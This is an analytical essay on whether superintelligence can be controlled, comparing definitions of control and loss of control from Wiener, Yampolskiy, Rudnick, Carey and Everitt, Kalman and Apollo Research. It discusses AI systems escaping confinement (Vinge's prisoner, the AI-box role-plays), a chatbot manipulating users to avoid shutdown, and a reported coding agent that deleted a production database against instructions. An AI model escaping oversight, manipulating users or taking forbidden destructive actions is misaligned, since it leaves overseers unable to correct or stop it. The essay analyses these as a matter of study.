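# Is Superintelligence Uncontrollable, and Can the Claim Be Made Precise Enough to Guide Policy?

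## What do people mean when they call superintelligence uncontrollable?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly outperforms the best human minds across nearly all cognitive domains. Nobody has built one yet. Control, in the broad sense, is the ability of named people to direct, limit, correct or stop a system. Many researchers, campaigners and legislators believe that people could not control a superintelligence, and some conclude that nobody should ever build one. People have made this claim for more than sixty years and have meant quite different things by it.

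### How developers make and run an AI system

A payroll program follows instructions that a programmer wrote, so when it pays someone the wrong amount, a colleague can find the faulty line and correct it. Today's leading AI systems are built around neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers. Engineers write the code that defines the function and the code that adjusts the numbers, but nobody writes the numbers themselves, so the system's behaviour doesn't come from lines that someone could find and correct in the same way.

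Training sets the numbers in a language model's network. A program feeds the network text, and the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The program then calculates whether raising or lowering each number slightly would have made the actual next word more probable, and makes that small change. After trillions of words, the network can continue almost any kind of text, which requires considerable knowledge of grammar, arithmetic, programming and people. Developers then refine it through post-training, in which they reward answers that people prefer or solutions that pass an automatic check, and adjust the network to make the rewarded behaviour more common. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment, gains in capability increasingly come from post-training.

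The resulting numbers are the model's weights. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto specialised chips, usually in a data centre. Compute means the computing capacity used to train and run a model. With enough compute, thousands of copies of the same model can run at once.

A model by itself only produces output. An agent is a model inside a program that acts on that output. The model generates a command, the program carries it out (for example, by searching the web or editing a file), and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. This loop can run for hours without a person intervening.

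The weights contain no line that reads "be honest" or "stop when told to", so there is no such line to check or repair. Developers shape behaviour indirectly, through the data and the rewards, and test the system to find out how it behaves. They can inspect every weight, but they cannot yet tell from the weights how the system will behave in a situation nobody has tested.

### Superintelligence and the control problem

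The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic definition of an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Such a machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any human being (quoted in Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, 1993). Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. He called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion".

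The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term "superintelligence" standard. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, among them social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not single intellects and they do many things worse than one person does. Neither Good nor Bostrom supplied a test or a threshold. Both definitions require breadth, though, so a system that outperforms every living mathematician but does ordinary office work badly satisfies neither.

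Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the control problem its usual form. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes on the book for an online reading group, explains it by comparison with an old problem in economics, in which an employer wants an employee to carry out the employer's wishes but the employee has their own interests. A developer has the same problem with an AI system, but can't rely on watching how the system behaves, because a capable enough system might behave well only while doing so served its aims.

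Bostrom sorted the possible remedies into two classes, capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what a system can do. The standard example is boxing, in which operators isolate the system from the outside world as much as they can. But a system with no outside contact is useless, and small channels of contact are hard to close. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals so that it does not try to do harm. *Superintelligence 14*, from the same reading group, uses as its example the three laws that the novelist Isaac Asimov imagined building into robots, though in most of the stories the laws go wrong.

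Whichever class developers rely on, Bostrom thought they would have to put it in place before the system became superintelligent. The reason, according to a book summary published by the think tank IEET, is that the system might afterwards hold a decisive advantage over people, and it could be too late to constrain it.

Alignment is the match between what a system aims at and what people want, and motivation selection is an attempt to achieve it. A system can be aligned but out of control if it aims at exactly what people want and takes orders from nobody. A hostile system can still be under control if it is confined in a box it cannot escape.

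Some readers of Bostrom's book doubted that the problem was as hard as he made it out to be. The science writer Brian Clegg, whom *Superintelligence 13* quotes, thought Bostrom had given too little attention to cutting the power, by shutting down the power station if necessary. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called it an engineering problem and said that people will change the program when they dislike what an AI system does. Kelly's reply suits conventional software, such as a payroll program, better than it suits a neural network, which people can retrain but cannot edit line by line. Clegg's objection is harder to dismiss, and it depends on facts about hardware that have little to do with intelligence.

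### From checkers to superintelligence

The worry goes back to the first years of computing. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 forecast that machines would at some stage "take control". The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worked out how this could happen.

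In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began with a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. Between games it reviewed the record and adjusted the weights to fit what had won. After ten to twenty hours of play it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines already escape "the completely effective control" of their makers. The program is a distant ancestor of today's models, whose weights are also set by a learning procedure that people wrote.

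Wiener's argument was mainly about speed. People may well be able to understand any machine they build eventually, but that can be long after the machine has finished its task. An operator with a working off switch can still lack the information to know when to use it. Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that if nobody can step in effectively once the machine is running, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

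None of this requires a machine cleverer than a person or implies that control is impossible in principle. Wiener made one stronger remark, about slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Later writers have relied heavily on that sentence, which Wiener supported with the analogy of a clever Greek slave who ends up managing a duller Roman master.

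Good was more hopeful, or at least left the matter open. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) thought the outcome could be utopia or extermination and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", an early form of what was later called motivation selection. In 1965, Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is the whole control problem, and Good did not say how to meet it.

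Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, denied that the proviso could be met. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and offered a thought experiment in which you are shut in a house with a limited data link to your captors. They think a million times more slowly than you do, so a year of your thinking takes about half a minute of theirs. Vinge had little doubt that within some years of your own time you would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free. Vinge also argued that building rules into the machine would not help, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it weaker than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. The thought experiment is vivid but weak as proof, because it assumes that the prisoner wants to get out and that the captors act on the advice.

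### Yampolskiy's thesis

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to turn this line of thought into a result in a preprint, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), and a later journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they spend resources on it, but Yampolskiy could find no proof or rigorous argument that people can control highly capable AI, even in principle. The existing literature on the question consisted of blog posts and forum comments, in which neither optimists nor pessimists offered proof.

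Yampolskiy collected several dozen definitions of the control problem and reduced them to one question: how can people stay "safely in control" while still benefiting from an intelligence greater than their own? He then focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Researchers in cryptography and computational complexity usually study worst cases too. Yampolskiy also argues that a method that could control the hardest kind of system would work on the easier kinds, and that technical progress will eventually force people to face the hardest kind.

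If we could control a superintelligence in the worst case, we could also control one in easier cases, but failure in the worst case doesn't imply failure in the easier ones. Even if nobody can control a machine that endlessly rewrites itself, somebody might still be able to control a superintelligence whose makers had prevented it from doing so. Yampolskiy accepts that a program that plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable, and he leaves everything between that and the worst case for future work.

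Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. At best, they can make it safer, but never 100 per cent safe. He holds that this is not enough, because "there is no such thing as partial safety" when human survival is at stake.

Some arithmetic shows that that sentence is only partly right. If a system has a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that kills everyone, and each year is independent, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. A safeguard that works 99 years in 100 is therefore a poor one. But if the yearly risk falls to one in ten thousand, the chance of surviving the century rises to 99 per cent, so degrees of safety matter a great deal. Yampolskiy agrees by the end of the paper, where he says that making AI safer in proportion to people's efforts is "a lot better than doing nothing". The claim that any remaining risk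 of extinction is too much may be sound, but it is a judgement about what people should accept, and no theorem about machines can establish it.

### Why the wording matters now

In September 2026 legislators announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States and introduced one in the United Kingdom, and both bills rest on the claim that nobody could control it. A law has to tell companies what they may not build, so it matters what this claim means. If it means that nobody can control superintelligence perfectly, the same is true of aircraft and banks, which no parliament bans. If it means that nobody can control superintelligence at all, that would be a much stronger reason for a ban. Loose wording also hides or exaggerates how much experts disagree. Among the opinions in Yampolskiy's survey, Baumann gives successful alignment a 90 per cent chance, lowered to 80 to allow for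 the views of people who disagree, while another writer gives humanity about a 1 per cent chance. But Baumann's estimate is about systems that broadly follow their operators' goals, with no deadline, while the other is about fully automated minds and the next twenty years.

The claim's meaning therefore depends on both which systems it covers and what the speaker means by control. An argument about a superintelligence that rewrites itself may not apply to one that cannot, or to the strongest model now on sale. Control can mean a working off switch, obedience to orders, or a good result that nobody had to order, and Yampolskiy's paper alone lists four types.

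The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, noted that "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that." The claim that superintelligence is uncontrollable comes in three strengths. The no-design version holds that people could not control superintelligence under any possible design. The conclusion of Yampolskiy's paper asserts outright that "no such design is possible". The no-guarantee version holds only that no method could guarantee control, though control might in fact last. The same paper's abstract claims no more than this, because it qualifies control with the word "fully". The present-methods version holds that people would not control a superintelligence built by today's methods or anything like them. It does not cover methods that nobody has yet invented.

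## What would count as controlling such a system?

Yampolskiy illustrates four types of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and stops at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for an order, but stops at the gym because it has calculated that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

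A passenger with explicit, implicit or aligned control who dislikes the result can give another order. Under delegated control the passenger gives no order, and Yampolskiy accepts that the AI is then in control. He does not recommend literal obedience either, since orders can be ambiguous, contradictory or malicious. He concludes that neither arrangement provides both control and safety, because people who stay in charge may order something terrible, and people who hand over the decisions are no longer in charge.

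Control and safety are different. A pilot who deliberately crashes an aircraft is in control of it, but nobody on board is safe. The danger that people will give a machine bad orders is a good reason to restrict who may give them, but it isn't evidence that the machine would disobey.

### Aguirre's five requirements

Obedience may not be enough for control if the person giving the orders has no idea what the system is doing. "How can we control something that we can neither understand nor predict?" asks Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, which condenses a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. Aguirre has since listed five requirements for meaningful human control:

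- comprehensibility, so that people can understand what the system is doing
- goal modification, so that they can change what it aims at
- behavioural boundaries, so that they can set limits on what it does
- decision override, so that they can reverse a particular decision
- emergency shutdown

Aguirre argues that a superintelligence could not meet these requirements, mainly because it would be much faster and more complex than the people in charge of it.

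Comprehensibility is the most contentious requirement for control. Riders control horses without knowing how a horse's brain works, although they can usually predict what the horse will do. Developers can't predict a large neural network's behaviour from its weights, so if the requirement is read strictly, no such network is under meaningful control today. On a looser reading, people need to understand a system only well enough to supervise it. A superintelligence might meet that standard by explaining itself, if people could check its explanations.

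One definition in Yampolskiy's survey is nearly the opposite. It describes control as the ability to keep or regain control of a situation, "especially in cases where the human is unable to successfully comprehend or instruct" the system in the normal way.

### Shutdown instructability

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) defined one kind of control mathematically. They started from corrigibility, a system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues had described corrigibility informally in 2015. They said a corrigible system must tolerate correction, must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, must repair its safety measures or report that they are broken, and must ensure that any new agents it creates are also corrigible. Carey and Everitt wanted a definition precise enough to prove theorems about, so they considered only the order to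 shut down.

Their example is a chatbot whose developers trained it to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot acts twice. Before the user decides whether to leave, it can influence the decision through the conversation. Afterwards, it can stop or it can open a new chat window and carry on. Let H be the user's request, with H = 0 meaning "shut down", and let S = 0 mean that the system has in fact shut down. U is the value of the outcome to the user, with zero as a neutral level. The system is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

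- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the user requests shutdown, the system shuts down with certainty, and so does any other agent it has set running. The "do" means that the request is imposed from outside, so a system cannot pass merely by making sure that the request never comes.
- **Vigilance:** the system ensures that the user requests shutdown whenever, given what the user can observe, the expected value of letting it continue is lower than the expected value of stopping it.
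- **Caution:** the expected value of U if the system shuts down is at least zero.

The caution condition rules out a system that obeys every shutdown order but avoids shutdown by making itself so indispensable that a sensible user would never give the order.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable system has an expected value to the user of at least zero. In situations where continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant user asks for shutdown and an obedient system stops, so the user gets the value of stopping. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So on average the user does at least as well as if the system had always stopped, and the caution condition guarantees that always stopping has an expected value of at least zero. Suppose half of all users gain 1 from a conversation, half lose 1, and stopping is worth 0. If the chatbot never manipulates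 anyone and always obeys, the users who would lose 1 end the conversation and get 0, so the average value is 1/2, compared with 0 if the chatbot never stops.

The guarantee holds only on average, so bad outcomes remain possible. It also permits some manipulation, as long as the system compensates for it. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more compute. Shutdown is harder for complex systems than for simple machines. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has passed its work to other agents could achieve nothing.

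Building such a system is harder still. Carey and Everitt examined three earlier proposals and found that each yields control only under strong assumptions. Two are meant to remove the system's incentive to influence the shutdown request, and the third has the system learn what the user wants and pursue it. Carey and Everitt's own algorithm chooses the most rewarding behaviour among those that meet the three conditions, so it works by construction. But a designer would need to know the user's true values to calculate vigilance and caution exactly, and a designer who knew those values could tell the system to maximise them instead.

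### Control is different from alignment

A system can also stop at the right moments without following instructions. Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the user, whether or not anyone asks. They describe a chatbot that manipulates users who would be better off leaving into asking to stay, and then does the opposite of what they ask. The chatbot stops when it should, but its users don't control it.

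The difference shows when the user changes their mind. Suppose the user of this chatbot now cares only about being obeyed. The chatbot still does the reverse of what the user says, so the outcome is worth −1 to them, while a shutdown would have been worth 0. Carey and Everitt call a system "non-obstructive" if it never leaves people worse off, on average, than shutdown would, even if what they want changes. They prove that a system is non-obstructive under every change of mind that leaves the user vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Shutdown alignment does not guarantee that a system is non-obstructive.

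A system can be aligned by luck, by good design or because it has correctly inferred what people want. Control is the power to change what happens when alignment fails. Someone who was certain that an aligned system would stay aligned would have little practical need for control, though they might still want to make decisions themselves.

Another theorem shows when alignment brings a degree of control. If a system is unsure what the user wants, is cautious, can reliably shut itself down and does not shut down every time, it can be shutdown aligned only by letting the user give an informed instruction and following it. The instruction is valuable because the system is uncertain. A superintelligence that could work out people's wishes without asking would not need the instruction, so alignment may stop bringing this control once a system becomes very capable.

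### Steering a system and keeping it out of danger

Control engineers have had an exact definition of controllability since 1960, when Rudolf Kalman formalised the concept, according to IEEE's *Controllability*. Kalman complained in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* that despite decades of technical progress, "our understanding of fundamental aspects of control has remained superficial." Gilbert (1963) quotes his definition, under which a system is controllable if some control action can take it from any initial state to any desired state in a finite time.

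For linear systems there is a simple test. Describe the system's state at time t by a list of n numbers, x(t), and the operator's input by u(t). The state then changes according to

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t),

where the matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself and B describes where the input acts. An input pushes the state in the direction B. One step later, the system's own motion has turned that push into AB, then A²B, and so on. If the columns B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B include n independent directions, the operator can combine pushes to reach any state. This is Kalman's rank condition, which Chen, in *Controllable and Observable Subspaces*, derives for students at the University of Washington.

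Suppose a system has two quantities and an input that acts only on the first, so that B = (1, 0). Let A = diag(1, 1.1), so the first quantity keeps its value until the operator changes it and the second grows by 10 per cent a step. Then AB = (1, 0), the same as B. Controlling both quantities requires two independent directions, and B and AB provide only one, so the system is uncontrollable. If the second quantity starts at 1, it reaches about 2.6 after ten steps and 117 after fifty, whatever the operator does.

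If 1.1 is changed to 0.9, AB is still (1, 0), so the system remains uncontrollable in the technical sense. But the second quantity now shrinks to 0.35 after ten steps and to 0.005 after fifty. Engineers call such a system stabilizable, because the parts the operator can't influence shrink on their own and the operator can keep the rest from growing. If the only danger is that the second quantity becomes large, this system is safe even though it is uncontrollable.

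A controllable system can also pass through harmful states on its way to a safe one. If growth is again 10 per cent but the input acts on both quantities, then B = (1, 1) and AB = (1, 1.1). These point in different directions, so the system is controllable. From the state (0, 1), the operator can reach (0, 0) in two steps with the inputs −12.1 and 12.1, but the state after the first step is (−12.1, −11). If any value beyond 5 in either direction does harm, the operator has caused harm before reaching (0, 0).

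Kalman's condition also puts no limit on the size of the input. Once the second quantity passes 10, it grows by more than 1 per step. An operator who can push by at most 1 per step can't bring it back after that, even though the system still passes the rank test.

Being able to steer a system to any state is therefore different from being able to keep it out of harmful ones, and either can be possible without the other. This distinction doesn't depend on linearity, so it still applies to a superintelligence, which would hardly be linear and whose A and B nobody can write down. A proof that people could not steer a superintelligence to every state would not show that it would harm them. Anyone who uses uncontrollability as a warning has to show that people could not keep the system out of the harmful states, or at least that they could not count on it.

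### Control as getting what people want

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. It moves the discussion away from control over machines with the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway. Honest lottery players don't control whether they win either, because they cannot do so reliably.

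Chin and colleagues say that a controller needs four things. It must be able to set, change and abandon goals. It needs a working control loop, in which something repeatedly senses the situation, decides what to do and intervenes. A thermostat that measures the temperature only once a year doesn't have one. The means the controller uses must also have enough capacity to cope with disturbances, so a thermostat fails if its heater is too weak for a blizzard. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby turned this requirement into a law. Finally, the parts of the system must have goals that fit the overall goal. A delivery company doesn't steer its vehicles itself, but it stays in control of its deliveries if its drivers want to arrive on time.

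On this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. A court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can check has lost some control over its verdicts, though no AI system has taken over the court. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can already cause people to lose control. People can also stay in control of what they care about without directing every system involved, as a shepherd moves a flock without steering each sheep. A passenger on the way to the gym might count as in control if getting fitter was their own goal and they could still drop it.

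A weakness of the definition is that Chin and colleagues let the people who set a goal decide what counts as plausible and as reliable. People who gradually stopped wanting anything the machines did not provide would achieve all their goals. Chin and colleagues do count it as a loss of control when an AI system entices people to replace productive goals with unproductive ones, but outsiders could find it very hard to tell whether people had adapted sensibly or given up.

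### Whose control, and how much?

The phrase "human control" leaves open which humans have control. The blogger aelkus, in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, points out that Wiener's favourite fable, in which a sorcerer's apprentice can't stop an enchanted broom, takes the viewpoint of the person who set it going. Users can lack control of a system that someone else controls. A story by the pseudonymous security writer SwiftOnSecurity follows Jessica, a teenager with an old hand-me-down laptop. She can't afford antivirus software and has no time to learn the free alternatives, and eventually an intruder records her through the laptop's camera and microphone. As aelkus explains, the computer security field developed around protecting military organisations from foreign intelligence services, so its products suit users with far more money and expertise than Jessica has.

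Shutdown instructability is a property of a system together with a particular person, so a superintelligence could obey one executive perfectly and ignore everyone else. Control by a government would be broader, but it could still leave its citizens and every other country without a say. Carey and Everitt suggest that a democratic process might improve on control by individual users, though they note that a majority can also make harmful requests. Chin and colleagues treat individuals, organised groups and humanity as separate scales, and control can be lost at any one of them while it is kept at the others. One definition in Yampolskiy's survey requires that no advanced AI system anywhere escapes human control, so a company's perfect control of its own model would fall far short of meeting it.

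Some forms of control over AI might be undesirable, according to an argument by the philosopher Sven Nyholm that Chin and colleagues summarise. Nyholm holds that self-control is usually good but that control over others, as in slavery, is not.

The definitions also differ on whether control comes in degrees. Under Kalman's test, a system is either controllable or not. Carey and Everitt require obedience and vigilance with probability one, so a system that ignores one shutdown order in a billion fails. They defend this strictness by arguing that any lapse leaves some possible world in which people suffer because they could not control the system. Chin and colleagues think nobody ever has absolute control, since no goal is certain, every control loop can fail, no system can handle every disturbance, and most organisations depend on people who have goals of their own. They also cite a "control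 paradox" described by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, in which a manager who supervises skilled staff too closely gets worse results and so loses control of what mattered more.

Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, go further and say that outsiders can disturb a complex social system but never command it. If they are right, nobody has ever controlled a government or a market, and an uncontrolled superintelligence would be less novel than it sounds. Watson and Brezovec recommend watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it instead. Chin and colleagues reply that this is already a large part of control.

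### When has control been lost?

Definitions of losing control vary as much as definitions of having control. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), compares two definitions that came out of long consultations. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, control is lost only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

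Whether people have already lost control of an AI system can depend on which of the two definitions we use. In one real incident, a coding agent deleted a company's entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. Stix and colleagues argue that this could count as loss of control under the Code, because the user could not reliably direct the system. It does not count under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because regaining control was easy.

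Stix and colleagues propose grading events instead, by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a United States government threshold for events of national importance.

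To see what other researchers meant by loss of control, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, and none is small enough to count as a deviation.

The grading is useful because it covers both a deleted database and the end of the world without treating them as the same thing. However, the evidence behind the two scales is thin. Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both. Their graph therefore can't distinguish a short, enormous disaster from a smaller one that nobody can stop. They also consider only harmful outcomes, so a superintelligence that took orders from nobody but treated everyone well would not appear on the scale,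 even though people would have completely lost control of it by most of the other definitions.

### A system that obeys shutdown but that nobody understands

Imagine that a superintelligence runs a country's electricity grid and its medical research. Whenever an authorised official orders a shutdown, the system and all its copies stop within a second. Nobody can follow its reasoning or predict what it will do next. It has done no harm so far.

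| Definition | Do people control the system? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit or implicit control | For one order | It obeys "stop". Its response to other orders is an open question. |
| Aguirre's five requirements | No | It offers emergency shutdown but not comprehensibility. |
| Shutdown instructability | Perhaps | It is obedient. Vigilance depends on the officials, and caution depends on what a blackout would cost. |
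| Kalman's controllability | Not on these facts | "Off" is one state, and the definition requires that people can reach all of them. |
| Setting and achieving goals | For some goals | Officials can reliably turn it off. They may be unable to tell whether it is serving their other goals. |
| EU Code of Practice | Unclear | They can shut it down but may be unable to direct it, and the "or" in the Code could mean that losing one ability is enough. |
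| International AI Safety Report | They have not lost control | Shutdown is a clear path to regaining it. |
| Severity and persistence | They have not lost control so far | There is no harm to grade. |

Most of the disagreement is about whether an off switch is much use to people who don't know when to use it. Such people lack what engineers call observability, the ability to work out a system's state from its outputs. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs reveals only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable.

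In one of Chen's examples, a system passes Kalman's test but can still change without the gauge showing it. The input changes a first quantity, which operators can read on the gauge. A second quantity, which has no gauge, adds up all the past values of the first. Because the system passes the test, the right inputs could bring both quantities to any values. But if the operators hold the first quantity at 1 for fifty steps, the second rises by 50 while the gauge stays at 1.

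The officials in charge of the imagined superintelligence are in much the same position. Carey and Everitt's definition does not strictly require them to understand the system. Officials who know almost nothing about it can still be vigilant by ordering a shutdown every time, though they then get no benefit from it. The more they know about what it will do, the fewer unnecessary shutdowns they need to order. Even when the switch works perfectly, officials who lack understanding must therefore order some shutdowns that are unnecessary, and a government that depended on the system for electricity would be under pressure not to order them.

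The switch can also stop only the system's further actions, however well the officials understand the system. Stix and colleagues define persistence as both how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and how hard it is to interrupt the harm it has already set in motion. Shutdown addresses only the first. If the medical research has already released a dangerous virus, the virus will keep spreading even if the officials turn the system off within a second.

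## Is the claim true by definition, or does it say something about the world?

Rudnick (2019) argues in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* that a controllable superintelligence is a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor. If that is right, no advance in engineering could produce one, and we can know this without waiting for evidence.

### Rudnick's argument

Rudnick sets the argument out in ten steps. Three premises do the work:

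- **Premise 1:** a superintelligence is, by its nature, more intelligent than every human.
- **Premise 3:** whoever solves the control problem can limit in some way what a superintelligence can do.
- **Premise 5:** whoever limits what a superintelligence can do is at least as intelligent as it is.

If people have solved the control problem, then by premise 3 at least one person can limit what the superintelligence does, and by premise 5 that person is at least as intelligent as it is. But by premise 1 no such person exists, so people cannot have solved the control problem. Rudnick uses "impossible" to mean that there is no possible world, however different from ours, in which humans control a superintelligence.

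The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is hard to reject, because a system that some human outperformed would by definition not be a superintelligence. Premise 3 requires only some limit, of any kind, so the argument, if it is sound, rules out even an off switch.

Premise 5 is different, because the meaning of "intelligent" does not imply that only an equal can impose a limit. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* opens with a similar claim from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, that "greater intelligence will always find a way" around the measures of a lesser one. Rudnick agrees with Kurzweil about control but thinks Kurzweil never explained why.

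### The fungus and the ant

Rudnick's test case is *Ophiocordyceps*, a fungus that infects ants. It makes an ant bite down on a leaf high in a tree, then grows out of the ant's body and infects other ants. Researchers found the fungus in the ant's muscles but not in its brain, so it seems to force the ant's movements without changing what the ant wants. In Bostrom's terms, this is capability control by something much less intelligent than the ant.

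Rudnick correctly replies that premise 5 covers only superintelligences, and an ant isn't one. It is fine to narrow a claim to the cases where it holds, but the narrower claim needs its own support. Applied to people, premise 5 means that if they limit what a superintelligence can do, they are at least as intelligent as it is. According to premise 1, they are not. Together, the two premises amount to the conclusion that people cannot limit what a superintelligence can do. Premise 5 does claim a little more, since it also covers dogs and weaker machines as controllers, but a reader who doubts the conclusion has just as much reason to doubt the premise. We can't test the premise against experience either, because every known case of a weaker controller now falls outside it and no superintelligence exists to test it on.

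Rudnick admits that nobody knows for certain why superintelligences should be special. One suggestion is that there may be a threshold, as there seems to be for consciousness, above which only sufficient intelligence can impose limits. Rudnick also cites two role-plays in which Yudkowsky acted as an AI system confined to a text link. Both times, the person guarding the link let him out, despite being offered $10 to keep him in.

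The threshold is a guess. The role-plays show that a box can fail, but not that every box will, as premise 5 requires. They are also evidence about how people behave, so an argument that depends on them is no longer true by definition.

Rudnick relies mainly on an analogy with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any human. A person can beat it only by cheating, for example by taking days over each move while AlphaZero gets minutes, or by getting help from a stronger computer. Rudnick argues that controlling a superintelligence is also a game, but one whose only rules are the laws of physics, so the more intelligent player wins. But the laws of physics allow both of those cheats, since operators can run a system slowly or use other computers to check its work. Whether that would be enough against a superintelligence depends on the machines and people involved, not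 on the definition of intelligence.

### Limits that people set in advance

Rudnick takes two objections to premise 5 seriously. The first concerns a "seed AI", a system of modest ability that improves itself until it is superintelligent. People wouldn't need superhuman intelligence to give it a goal while it is still weak, and the system would have a reason to keep that goal. If it values human happiness, it will expect to produce less happiness if its values change. Yudkowsky and Bostrom compared this to Gandhi, who did not want to kill anyone and so would have refused anything that would make him want to. The second objection is that a superintelligence could simply agree when people ask it not to harm them. This is logically possible, and a single such case would refute premise 5, however unlikely it is.

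Rudnick replies that neither case is "significant" control. A limit is significant only if it would not have existed without human action and it lasts as long as the system does. The speed of light limits every superintelligence, but humans did not create that limit. A goal lasts only while the system consents to it, and the system can withdraw that consent. Gandhi's values could have changed after a brain injury, and a machine's could change if a cosmic ray altered a bit. Rudnick therefore rewrites premises 3 and 5 to refer only to significant limits.

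This reply is partly right. A limit that might vanish at any moment is poor protection against extinction, and a system that behaves well only because it wants to is aligned but not clearly under control. But the reply supports a weaker conclusion than the one Rudnick set out to prove, that people cannot control a superintelligence. Rudnick dismisses the built-in goal because we cannot know it will last, but it might last. In some possible world no cosmic ray strikes, the system keeps its goal for as long as it exists, and the people who chose that goal have limited the system throughout. Rudnick can exclude this world only by requiring that the limit be certain to last, and then the argument shows only that people cannot guarantee control.

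Even the revised premise 5 has a simple counterexample. Suppose a superintelligence runs on a sealed computer with no connections and a battery that lasts an hour. People chose the battery, and the limit lasts as long as the system does, because both end when the power runs out. The system might find a way out within the hour, but Rudnick's argument requires its failure to be a contradiction, and there is nothing contradictory about the system failing.

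Someone could still make the claim true by definition, by saying that a "truly" superintelligent system is one that nobody can limit. Then a machine that surpassed every living scientist but stayed confined would not count as superintelligent. Nobody could refute the claim, but we would learn nothing from it about whether the machines that companies are trying to build will stay confined.

A very strict definition of control also makes the claim true by definition. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that the order "Disobey this order" reveals a limit on explicit control, because a system that obeys it also disobeys it. A human employee couldn't carry out that order either, but we wouldn't conclude from this that the employee is out of control.

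### Five blanks to fill in

To say something about the world, the claim has to specify what it covers. It can be written as a sentence with five blanks:

*Controllers P cannot keep any system of class S under control of kind C for time T with a chance of failure no higher than e.*

The class S could include every possible superintelligence, only those that rewrite themselves, or only those that companies could build with today's methods. A wider class makes the claim stronger and easier to refute.

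The kind of control, C, could be a working off switch, Aguirre's five requirements or any of the other definitions. Haider chooses a demanding one, "complete control", which means that people can fully predict what a system will do and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. Even if people could not have complete control, they might still be able to switch the system off.

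The controllers, P, might be one company, a government or everyone on Earth, with or without the help of other AI systems. Rudnick accepts that an even more intelligent machine could control a superintelligence. So if P includes people who already control such a machine, Rudnick's conclusion doesn't follow directly, though we would still need to explain how they came to control it.

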